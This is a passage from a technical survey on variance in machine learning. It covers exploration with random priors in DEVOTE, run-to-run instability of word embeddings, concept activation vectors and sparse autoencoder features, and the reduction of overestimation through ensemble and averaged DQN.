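On CartPole, an easier balancing task, the difference was only one to three points with 1,000 transitions, and every method scored 100 with 100,000. The Epinet version ranked in the top three on each of five Atari games. Chenreddy and Delage prove that SAC-N is a special case of their method, but they don't guarantee that the worst case lies below the true value. Their comparisons on the smaller tasks used only shared targets, so they don't show whether a better-shaped set would match independent targets.

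### Random priors in exploration

An exploring agent also needs disagreement to pass through its targets, so that it can recognize actions that lead towards unfamiliar states. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) identified three ways this can fail and combined remedies for them in an algorithm called DEVOTE.

Disagreement between ensemble members can disappear in gaps between clusters of data. Prior functions are meant to prevent this, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that ordinary random networks were nearly linear over the range tested. A trainable network that cancels a nearly linear prior at two clusters will tend to cancel it between them too.

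They replaced these networks with sums of random cosine waves,

p(x) = √(2/m) [ cos(ω₁·x + b₁) + … + cos(ωₘ·x + bₘ) ],

with random frequencies ω and offsets b. A setting called the length scale determines how quickly the waves vary. With short waves, fitting the prior at the data points reveals little about its values in the gaps.

They tested the idea on eight regression data sets, holding out the middle third of the points along one input. The first column below shows how well the uncertainty separated familiar points from held-out points with unusually large errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second shows the correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the error.

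| Source of uncertainty | Separation | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary random priors | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The cosine priors were better at identifying unfamiliar inputs, which exploration requires, but worse than the bootstrapped ensemble at showing how large the errors were.

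In TD learning, the prior can also leak into the reward signal. With member k's value again written as fₖ + pₖ, the trainable part fₖ learns as though the reward were

r + γpₖ(s′, a′) − pₖ(s, a).

Suppose the real reward is 0, the prior is 3 at the current state and −2 at the next, and γ is 0.99. The trainable network then receives an apparent reward of −4.98. Over a long path these extra terms largely cancel, so they would be harmless if the network fitted them perfectly. But a real network makes errors in fitting them, and TD learning spreads those errors to other states.

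To keep the signals apart, DEVOTE splits the trainable network into three parts, each with its own target:

- The base network b learns ordinary values from r + γb(s′, a′).
- The corrector cₖ learns −pₖ(s, a), so that it cancels the prior wherever there are data.
- The uncertainty network uₖ learns from γ[ pₖ + cₖ + uₖ ](s′, a′).

The leftover, pₖ + cₖ, is close to zero in familiar places and usually not elsewhere. The uncertainty network sums the discounted future leftovers, so it works like a value function whose reward is unfamiliarity. Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that, for fixed targets and sufficiently flexible networks, the solution that minimizes these separate losses also minimizes the ordinary TD loss. The separate losses only stop one part from compensating for another's errors.

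The experiments tested this by estimating the values of fixed policies. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, the separate losses made the uncertainty estimates better at identifying unfamiliar states and predicting the size of errors, and brought the value estimates closer to the actual returns. On Cheetah, a running robot, the uncertainty estimates improved only with length scales of 2.5 or more, and ordinary TD learning badly overestimated values when the length scale was small. Both methods still made large errors in some rarely visited states.

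For exploration, DEVOTE uses the absolute value of the leftover, so leftovers of +2 at one unfamiliar state and −2 at the next don't cancel. It therefore measures the size of the uncertainty before spreading it backwards, as the shared-target design does. This order could in theory turn an exploration bonus into a penalty, but it improved exploration in the experiments.

The remaining failure develops during training. As the agent explores, familiar places stop being interesting and the targets for exploration keep moving. Networks can gradually lose the ability to adapt to such changes, and some of their units become almost inactive. DEVOTE counters this with soft resets, which periodically move the weights part of the way towards new random values:

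new weights = (1 − λ) × current weights + λ × random weights.

The method resets only the uncertainty network and the exploration policy, so the agent keeps what it has learned about rewards. In a U-shaped maze, an agent without resets was still confined to the first part after 500,000 steps, while one with λ = 0.5 had moved into the other corridor. Across five runs per setting, stronger resets increased the area explored and reduced the number of inactive units. But a moderate reset could remove nearly all the inactive units and still leave much of the maze unexplored, so inactive units don't fully explain the poor exploration.

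Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared the complete algorithm, DEVOTE, with four others, including an ensemble with ordinary prior functions. With no task reward, DEVOTE explored more than any of them in a spiral maze and on Cheetah, and matched the best on a 50-by-50 version of the grid that Osband and colleagues used. The ensemble with ordinary priors did well in the spiral maze but gained little on the other two tasks. The grid result is surprising because similar ensembles had succeeded there before, though with a different learning algorithm and a reward to find.

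DEVOTE also earned the highest returns on two control tasks in which an easy reward leads the agent towards a dead end. In one, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall but has to find a detour. In the other, a robot arm earns reward for lifting a cube but has to discover where to put it.

Removing parts of the algorithm showed that their importance depended on the task. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving, while the cosine priors and separate losses mattered more on Cheetah. The best length scale ranged from 1 in the maze to 7.5 on Cheetah, and the researchers chose it for each environment in preliminary runs. They tested DEVOTE only on tasks where the agent receives positions and velocities directly. The cosine priors rely on the distance between inputs, which may be a poor measure of how similar two situations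 are when the inputs are camera images.

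## Variation in learned representations

Q-values from two networks can be compared by subtraction, but the coordinates of the networks' internal vectors have no shared meaning. Two networks can encode the same information with completely different numbers.

### Why raw vectors can't be compared

Suppose one network represents an input by the vector (3, 1), and a second network has learned the same representation with its axes rotated by a quarter turn, so its vector for that input is (−1, 3). The vectors differ greatly even though the representations differ only by a rotation. Averaging the vectors doesn't remove the effect of the rotation. Their mean, (1, 2), is shorter than either vector, and it would be zero if the second network's axes were rotated by half a turn.

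Some quantities do survive a rotation. In matrix terms, a rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix A for which AAᵀ is the identity. For any two row vectors u and v,

(uA)(vA)ᵀ = uAAᵀvᵀ = uvᵀ.

Dot products, lengths and angles are unchanged. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, uses this argument to show that two runs can be compared by their cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

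The same step shows why the outputs of a probe survive. A probe is a simple linear model that reads a property from a network's vectors by computing the score xwᵀ + b, where x is the vector, w the probe's weights and b a constant. If the second network's vectors are xA, a probe with weights wA gives

(xA)(wA)ᵀ + b = xwᵀ + b.

The weights wA also have the same Euclidean norm as w, so a penalty on the norm of the weights is the same for both probes. In the example, a probe with weights (1, 0) and b = 0 gives the first network's vector a score of 3. The matching probe for the second network, with weights (0, 1), also gives 3. But the first probe gives the second network's vector a score of −1, so each network needs its own probe.

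Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so researchers usually compare one of the following:

- **Nearest neighbours:** whether the same items lie closest to a given item in both networks.
- **Matched features:** whether each direction in one set has a close counterpart in another.
- **Subspaces:** whether two sets of directions span the same region, even if the individual directions differ.
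- **Outputs:** whether probes or other models trained on the vectors make the same predictions.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained 20 image networks with different seeds on a tenth of ImageNet. They then fitted probes to each network for two concepts, "snake" and boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas. At a given layer, the probes for each concept typically reached similar accuracy across networks. Accuracy also stayed the same when they removed the 10,000 training images that mattered most to the concept and retrained the networks. However, the test set for the second concept had only 20 images, so each image counted for five percentage points of accuracy and small changes would have gone unnoticed.

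*The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which overall accuracy hardly changed between runs but many individual predictions did. Schumacher et al. trained more than 150,000 node embeddings, which represent each member of a network, such as a paper in a citation network, by a vector. Longer vectors generally made two of the five methods more stable but often had an irregular or opposite effect on two others. The most stable vector length was not always the most accurate, so stability alone is a poor guide to quality.

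### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, trained so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Historians and social scientists use embeddings to study the people who wrote a set of texts, for example by listing the words closest to "marijuana" in court opinions. Their conclusions depend on those lists being reproducible.

Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested this with three designs:

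- **Fixed:** every run gets the same documents in the same order, so only the algorithm's own randomness varies.
- **Shuffled:** every run gets the same documents in a new order.
- **Bootstrap:** every run gets a resample of the documents.

The study used six collections of court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. For each collection and design, it trained 50 models with each of four algorithms and measured how much the cosine similarities between words varied. The similarities varied only a little more with shuffling than in the fixed design, but clearly more with resampling. The increase from resampling was smaller for the PPMI algorithm, which already drops frequent words at random in every design.

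Resampling also changed which words appeared in the nearest-neighbour lists. Antoniak and Mimno printed the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in the opinions of a US appeals court for each of seven resamples. The first list includes "viability", "abortion" and "fetus", while the last, which shares no words with the first, includes "stepfather", "groin" and "jaw". A researcher with only the first model might conclude that the judges associated pregnancy with abortion law, and one with only the fifth might conclude that they associated it with prisons and family visits.

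Variation was greater in small collections and when the resampling unit was a whole document instead of a sentence. A defendant's name may occur fifty times in one opinion and nowhere else, so a resample that omits that opinion contains no evidence about the name. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosine similarities over about 20 resamples, which avoids the rotation problem that comes with averaging vectors.

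Rettenmeier repeated the three designs on a much larger scale, training word2vec, GloVe and fastText on Wikipedia in seven languages. The study used at least 128 runs for each combination of language, algorithm and design, more than 10,000 models in total. It also showed that nearest-neighbour lists can exaggerate small differences between runs. In two word2vec runs on the English Wikipedia, eight of the ten words closest to "momentum" were the same. "Angular" fell from ninth place to eleventh, and so off the list, although its similarity to "momentum" only changed from 0.576 to 0.570.

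A word with many almost equally close neighbours will have an unstable list of nearest neighbours even if its vector barely moves. To test how much this matters, Rettenmeier predicted how often each word would keep its nearest neighbour if all similarities varied by the same amount, so that only the average spacing of the neighbours could make one word's list less stable than another's. The predictions correlated with the measured values at about 0.97 or higher for every language and algorithm, so neighbour lists are a poor way to identify words with unstable vectors.

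The number of neighbours used to measure stability also affects how individual words rank. For fastText, the stability ranking based on two neighbours had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ranking based on fifty. Averages over many words are less sensitive to this choice. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018), the average overlap for words of similar frequency was about the same whether the neighbour lists had ten words or a hundred.

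None of this affects Antoniak and Mimno's main result, because they compared the same words across designs and also measured the similarities directly. Rettenmeier also prefers a direct measure, the change in cosine similarity over a large random sample of word pairs. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference in cosine similarity between two runs on the Polish Wikipedia, based on 16 runs per design.

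| Algorithm | Fixed | Shuffled | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| GloVe | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| fastText | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

Shuffling the documents makes no difference to GloVe because GloVe shuffles its word counts internally in every run. With shuffled documents, the differences come from seed variance, and resampling adds data variance. If resampling leaves the seed variance unchanged, the squared figures imply that data variance is about 72% of the total for word2vec, 86% for GloVe and 36% for fastText.

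For word2vec and GloVe, the data mattered more than the seed, the opposite of what Jain and Bates found for image and text classifiers. A deep ensemble of either would therefore miss most of the variation. FastText was the least sensitive of the three algorithms to resampling in all seven languages, probably because it builds each word's vector from vectors for sequences of letters. A rare word's vector can then be learned partly from related words in other documents.

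Seed variance can still affect results, so comparing algorithms on a single run each could easily favor the wrong one. On a Finnish test with questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", fastText's score ranged from about 39% to 47% across 128 runs on the same articles in different orders.

### Concept directions

Researchers often look for a direction in a network's vectors that corresponds to a concept a person would recognize, such as stripes. A common choice is the concept activation vector, or CAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The method works as follows:

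1. Collect n examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and N random examples.
2. Pass them all through the network and record the vectors at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights, pointing towards the concept examples, are the CAV.

The network is fixed, so CAVs from different fits share the same coordinates and can be compared directly. They vary because of the choice of random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) measured this variation as the sum of the variances of the CAV's coordinates and found that it falls roughly as 1/N.

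The simplest kind of CAV shows why, since it uses no classifier and is just the mean of the concept vectors minus the mean of the random vectors. If the concept examples are fixed, only the mean of the random vectors varies, and the variance of a mean of N independent vectors is 1/N times that of a single vector. If one random vector has a total variance of 100, the CAV's variance is 2 with 50 random examples and 0.2 with 500.

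Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for logistic regression, assuming among other things that the fitted direction approaches a fixed limit as N grows. Their experiments with images, text, tables and mixed data agreed with this rate. The result doesn't cover variation from the concept examples, which are usually much scarcer. In Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, a concept has about 50 examples on average. If a different 50 would give a different direction, adding random images won't reveal or remove that difference. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept, fitted to different image collections, had low cosine similarity.

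#### Scores can stay unstable

A CAV is mainly used to test whether a concept influences the network's decisions. For each zebra image, the method calculates the image's sensitivity to the concept, which is how quickly the "zebra" output rises as the image's internal vector moves along the CAV. The TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. A score near 1 means that stripes raise the "zebra" output for nearly all the images, and 0.5 means no consistent effect.

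The sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But the TCAV score uses only the sensitivity's sign. If an image has a true sensitivity of 0.1, and the estimate from 100 random examples has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the sign will be right about 54% of the time. With 10,000 random examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the sign is right about 84% of the time. If the true sensitivity is exactly 0, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many examples are used.

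Including more zebra images may not help, because every image is scored with the same CAV. If the network responds to the images in similar ways, their signs tend to flip together. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance of TCAV scores may not shrink at all as N grows. They warn that an analyst could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

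Kim and colleagues recommended fitting several CAVs on separate sets of random examples and averaging their scores. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the variance of the average falls as 1/s, where s is the number of fits. But if the total number of random examples is limited, more fits mean fewer examples for each, so each CAV is noisier.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose using all the examples for one CAV and replacing the all-or-nothing vote with a gradual one. An image with sensitivity S contributes

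Φ(αS),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.02 and −0.02 count as 0.58 and 0.42, whereas the original score counts them as 1 and 0. Under a model with normally distributed errors, they prove that one choice of α gives the same average score as the repeated fits with no larger variance. Another choice turns each vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

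Splitting the examples across several fits and averaging the results doesn't improve the direction itself. With the difference-of-means CAV, ten fits on 100 random images each average to exactly the same vector as one fit on all 1,000. It therefore makes sense to use every example for the final direction and keep the separate fits for measuring how much it varies. For TCAV scores near 0.5, either averaging or gradual votes will make the result steadier. If the fits reuse the same concept examples, none of these methods reduces the variation from choosing those examples.

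### Sparse autoencoders

A CAV requires someone to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are networks that look for meaningful directions without labels. They read the activation vectors of another network, usually a language model, and decompose each one into a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

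Each entry of the list z measures how strongly one feature is active. The function f sets most of these entries to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest, as in a TopK SAE. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h. Researchers then try to interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

Many hoped that SAEs would reveal the features a language model really uses, in which case SAEs trained with different seeds should find the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights.

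All the SAEs take their input vectors from the same language model, so their features can be compared without correcting for rotation. But the order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 3,051 in another. Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

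Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs, with about 32,000 features, shared 42% when trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Matching each feature to its most similar counterpart gave almost the same result, so the matching method made little difference.

Paulo and Belrose then compared nine seeds of the smaller SAE. About 35% of one SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share was falling slowly as more seeds were compared. Rarely active features were the least likely to recur. Overlap was higher after longer training but lower for larger dictionaries and for TopK SAEs that allowed more active features. An older type of SAE, which penalizes the total activation instead of keeping the top k, was more consistent across seeds. This partly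 explains why earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found over 90% of features shared.

Features found by only one SAE were on average harder to interpret, but many had clear explanations. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed would find. A clear explanation is weak evidence that the language model uses the feature, since other researchers have obtained plausible explanations from SAEs trained on language models with random weights.

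#### Unstable features, stable subspaces

A feature may fail to recur because the second SAE missed that part of the activation space, or because it divided the same part differently. Take three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another SAE might instead learn

(⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔).

The two sets span the same space, but every cosine similarity between them is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no feature reaches the threshold of 0.7.

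In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on GPT-2 activations. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. The average feature recurred in about 75% of them. Most features recurred in nearly all the SAEs, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

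They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. To see how much each group mattered, they switched off random features from one group and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable features being active only about 40% as often on average. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm.

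The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated explanations of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Losing one of these unstable features because of the random seed therefore usually has little effect, though a few of them may matter in particular texts.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for shared subspaces in the directions of the unstable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also captured those of other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their direction in one SAE worked almost as well on another. They also built an artificial data set with known features confined to a low-dimensional space, and SAEs recovered the space but not the individual features.

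The real subspaces were large. The unstable features' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, was about 59% to 65% of the full dimension, compared with about 80% for stable features. Two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier's transfer and the artificial example are important evidence.

These comparisons all hold the language model fixed, so they show how much the features depend on the SAE's seed, but not whether a retrained language model would have the same features.

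#### Combining several autoencoders

Since each SAE finds only some of the features, it is natural to combine several. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two ways to do so. In "naive bagging", J SAEs with different starting weights reconstruct the same activation vector, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions:

ĥ = (ĥ₁ + ĥ₂ + … + ĥ_J) / J.

Every SAE trains on the same data, so despite its name this method is a deep ensemble rather than Breiman's bagging. Gadgil and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the starting weights and considered resampling impractical for data sets with up to billions of activations.

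Averaging the reconstructions is equivalent to joining the dictionaries and dividing every activation by J, the number of SAEs. Eight SAEs with 16,384 features each give a dictionary of 131,072. A feature found by all eight appears eight times at an eighth of its strength, so its copies add up to the original, while a feature found by only one SAE stays at an eighth. Averaging gives more weight to reproducible features, but it fills the dictionary with near-duplicates.

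The other method, boosting, avoids much of this redundancy by training the SAEs in sequence:

1. Train the first SAE on the activation vectors.
2. Subtract its reconstructions to get the residuals, the part it failed to reproduce.
3. Train the next SAE on the residuals, subtract its reconstructions, and repeat.
4. Add up all the reconstructions.

Suppose one coordinate of an activation vector is 10. Three bagged SAEs that reconstruct it as 7, 8 and 9 give an average of 8. With boosting, if the first SAE gives 8, the second trains on the remaining 2, and if the second recovers 1.5, the total is 9.5. Bagging reduces the variance between SAEs, whereas boosting mainly reduces the error they would otherwise share. Boosted SAEs must run one after another, while bagged ones can run in parallel.

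Gadgil and colleagues tested both methods on three language models: a one-layer model, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on 800 million tokens (words or pieces of words), chose settings so that each individual SAE explained close to 90% of the variance in the activations, and evaluated the results on 7 million other tokens. They compared each ensemble with a single larger SAE that had as many features as the whole ensemble and similar sparsity. The ensembles gave better reconstructions and more stable features, and did better at detecting concepts in text and at removing misleading correlations from a classifier. This suggests that the gain comes from combining different solutions and not just from having more features.

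Gerasimov and colleagues combined SAEs trained with different seeds into one SAE of the original size. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, while an SAE built from the least reproducible features did much worse. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to make the new SAE consist mostly of stable features. The further training shifted some of the selected features towards less reproducible directions, so those directions probably help with reconstruction even though different seeds divide them up differently.

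## Averaging across networks and across checkpoints

Averaging the outputs of several networks shrinks the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. This applies to any output the networks have in common, such as a Q-value, a class probability or a reward model's score. Averaging the reconstructions of several sparse autoencoders likewise weakens whatever only one of them has learned.

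### What an average removes

The output of one network on a fixed input is the sum of four parts:

true answer + bias + data error + seed error.

The bias is the average error over all possible data sets and seeds. The data error comes from the particular data set, so it is the same for every network trained on that data. The seed error is the rest of the error, and it differs from network to network. Both average zero. Their variances are the data variance and the seed variance, and we can estimate them from a grid of resamples and seeds.

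Now average K networks trained on the same data. All K contain the same bias and the same data error, so averaging leaves both unchanged. The K seed errors are independent, so their sum has K times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which gives the formula introduced earlier:

variance of the average = data variance + (seed variance)/K.

Suppose the data variance is 2 and the seed variance is 6. A single network then has a variance of 8, and averaging two networks reduces it to 5, six to 3 and twelve to 2.5. Averaging more networks can't bring it below the data variance of 2. Most of the reduction comes from the first few networks. Adding a second removes 3 units, while going from six to twelve removes only 0.5.

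Averaging also leaves the bias unchanged, and the expected squared error includes the square of that bias. If the outputs are 1.5 too high on average, the expected squared error is 8 + 2.25 = 10.25 for one network and 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 for the average of six.

Giving each network its own resample doesn't remove the limit. All the resamples come from the same original data set, so if that data set is misleading, the average of the networks will be too.

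The formula has another form, which is more convenient when networks share errors for other reasons. If each network's output has variance σ² and any two outputs have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = (σ²/K) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

In the example, σ² is 8 and the shared part is 2, so ρ is 2/8 = 0.25. For six networks, this gives a variance of (8/6) × 2.25 = 3, as before. Averaging K networks divides the variance by K if ρ is 0 and leaves it unchanged if ρ is 1.

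### How errors build up along a chain of states

Averaging can do more for value functions than for ordinary predictions, because one network's errors become part of another's targets.

In the corridor of three cells, each cell's target depends on the estimate for the next cell. Suppose that every time a network learns from its targets, it misses each one by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) calls this the target approximation error. It arises because training stops before the fit is perfect, the network can't represent every function, and the network has to generalize from a limited number of transitions.

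The last cell's target is the fixed reward for leaving the corridor, so its estimate has a variance of 1. With γ = 0.9, the middle cell inherits 0.9 times the last cell's error and adds an error of its own, for a variance of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The first cell's estimate has a variance of

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ = 2.47,

assuming that errors in different cells are uncorrelated. In a very long corridor with γ = 0.99, the variance would approach 50. The states furthest from the reward, where an agent often has to make its first decisions, therefore have the noisiest values.

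### How the maximum turns noise into overestimation

Errors in the value estimates also bias Q-learning's target upward, because the target takes the maximum over the next actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and a network's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger of the two is 6 unless both are 4, so the maximum averages 5.5. TD learning then passes the extra 0.5 back to earlier states, where another maximum can add to it.

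Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks*, describe this as a winner's curse. In general,

E[ maxₐ Q(s, a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q(s, a) ],

where E averages over repeated training runs. The gap depends on how noisy the estimates are. Anschel and colleagues cite a 1993 result for n equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. The overestimate in the target is then

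γε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it is 0.54. Halving the size of the errors halves it.

Overestimation can make a worse action look better because it raises some values more than others. It is larger where several actions have similar values, and at the start of long paths, where more error has built up. Raising every value by the same amount would be harmless, because the best action would still have the highest value.

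Averaging reduces this bias because noise causes it. If two independent networks estimate the values of the two actions, the mean estimate for each action is 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The larger of the two means is 5.375 on average, compared with 5.5 for a single network. The averaging has to come before the maximum, because averaging the two networks' maxima would still give 5.5 on average.

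### Ensemble-DQN and Averaged-DQN

Anschel and colleagues compare two ways of averaging before taking the maximum. Ensemble-DQN trains K networks from different random starts. All of them learn from the same target,

y = r + γ maxₐ′ [ mean of the K networks' Q(s′, a′) ],

and the mean of the K networks is also the final answer. This requires K times as much training as DQN.

Averaged-DQN trains only one network. DQN already saves a copy of the network at regular intervals to compute its targets, and Averaged-DQN keeps the last K copies instead of one. It averages their Q-values, both to compute targets with DQN's formula and to produce its final Q-value estimates. Computing a target means running K networks instead of one, but the number of weight updates, which take the most computation, doesn't change. With K = 1, the method is the same as DQN.

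The corridor shows how the two differ when K is 2. In Ensemble-DQN, every cell contributes two independent errors, each with a weight of ½. The squared weights sum to ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the first cell's variance is half of DQN's, or 1.23.

Averaged-DQN spreads the weight over more networks as errors propagate back. If the saved networks are numbered in order and network 10 is the latest, the estimate for the first cell is the mean of the estimates from networks 9 and 10, so their errors at that cell each have a weight of ½.

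Network 10 was trained on the middle-cell estimates of networks 9 and 8, and network 9 on those of networks 8 and 7. The middle-cell errors of networks 9, 8 and 7 therefore have weights of ¼, ½ (¼ + ¼) and ¼. Repeating the step for the last cell gives weights of ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛ for networks 8, 7, 6 and 5.

| Cell | Weights on the errors | Sum of squared weights | Discount factor squared | Contribution to variance |
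|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ½, ½ | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Middle | ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.375 | 0.81 | 0.304 |
| Last | ⅛, ⅜, ⅜, ⅛ | 0.313 | 0.656 | 0.205 |

Averaged-DQN's total is 1.01, compared with 1.23 for Ensemble-DQN and 2.47 for DQN. Both averaging methods contribute 0.5 in the first cell. Averaged-DQN gains its advantage further along the corridor, where it averages estimates that are already averages. Anschel and colleagues prove that this advantage holds for any K above 1 and any corridor with at least two states.

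The result depends on errors being uncorrelated from one saved network to the next. This assumption is doubtful because each network starts from the previous one's weights and learns from nearly the same data. With the standard DQN settings, only 1% of the stored transitions change between one saved network and the next. An error caused by missing data or by the limits of the network is likely to persist.

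A small correlation between the errors of saved networks removes Averaged-DQN's advantage. If the errors of any two saved networks in the same cell have correlation ρ, Averaged-DQN's variance is 2.47ρ + 1.01(1 − ρ). This exceeds Ensemble-DQN's 1.23 once ρ is above about 0.15, and it reaches 1.74 at ρ = 0.5. Ensemble-DQN stays at 1.23 because it averages separately trained networks, whose errors must be uncorrelated between members but don't need to change over time.

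### Results on Atari

Anschel and colleagues tested Averaged-DQN on three Atari games, with seven training runs of 120 million frames for each setting. The table gives the average final score, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (124) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | not reported |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) |
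| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) |

Averaging made the largest difference on Asterix, where DQN improved at first, then got steadily worse and finished slightly below the 210 points that random play earns. The value estimates fell as K increased, as they should if averaging reduces overestimation. On Breakout, DQN's runs differed mainly because the score sometimes dropped suddenly and recovered by the next test. Averaging made these drops much less common.

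Averaging didn't always make runs more alike. On Seaquest, the standard deviation across runs was higher with 10 or 15 networks than with DQN, although it was smaller relative to the much higher average score.

Training Ensemble-DQN on these games would have taken too much compute, so Anschel and colleagues compared it with Averaged-DQN only on a 20-by-20 grid with a reward in one corner. Averaged-DQN overestimated less, as the theory predicts. But the memory held every possible transition from the start, so the experiment excluded one likely cause of persistent errors.

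Liang and colleagues later tested both methods on four Atari games. Both reduced the variance and bias of the value estimates compared with DQN, and Averaged-DQN reduced them more than Ensemble-DQN did, but scores generally didn't improve. Low bias is also easier to achieve when an agent plays badly, because the values it has to estimate are small and nearly constant. A drop in variance or bias therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned better.

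Liang and colleagues attribute part of Ensemble-DQN's weak results to the similarity of its networks. Learning from the same batches of transitions and the same targets makes the networks more correlated. Their method, MeanQ, keeps the shared average target but lets each of five networks draw its own batches from a common memory. MeanQ had lower variance and higher scores than Ensemble-DQN.

MeanQ's estimates were steady enough that it didn't need a delayed target network. Without one, it learned slightly worse at first but soon outperformed the version that had one. DQN became much less stable without its target network.

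After 100,000 steps of play, MeanQ combined with several other improvements to DQN scored 68% higher on average across 26 games than SUNRISE, the best earlier method in the comparison. SUNRISE also uses an ensemble, but each of its networks learns from its own target. In further tests, neither a single network five times as large nor one updated five times as often matched MeanQ, so the gain didn't come just from extra computation.

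Shared average targets are therefore useful for reducing variance, even though they are a poor choice for measuring it.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Averaged-DQN averages outputs, so it has to run several networks for each prediction. For a large language model this would be very expensive. The alternative is to average the weights, number by number, which produces a single network of the original size. For weight vectors θ₁ to θ_K and an input x, the two methods compute

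average of outputs: [ f(x; θ₁) + … + f(x; θ_K) ] / K

output of averaged weights: f(x; (θ₁ + … + θ_K)/K).

The results are equal if the output is a linear function of the weights, but in a neural network they can be completely different. Take a network with two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, it computes the absolute value of its input, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A second network with weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function.

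For an input of −3, both networks output 3, so the average of their outputs is also 3. But averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starts causes the same problem on a larger scale, because nothing makes a hidden unit in one network match the unit in the same position in another.

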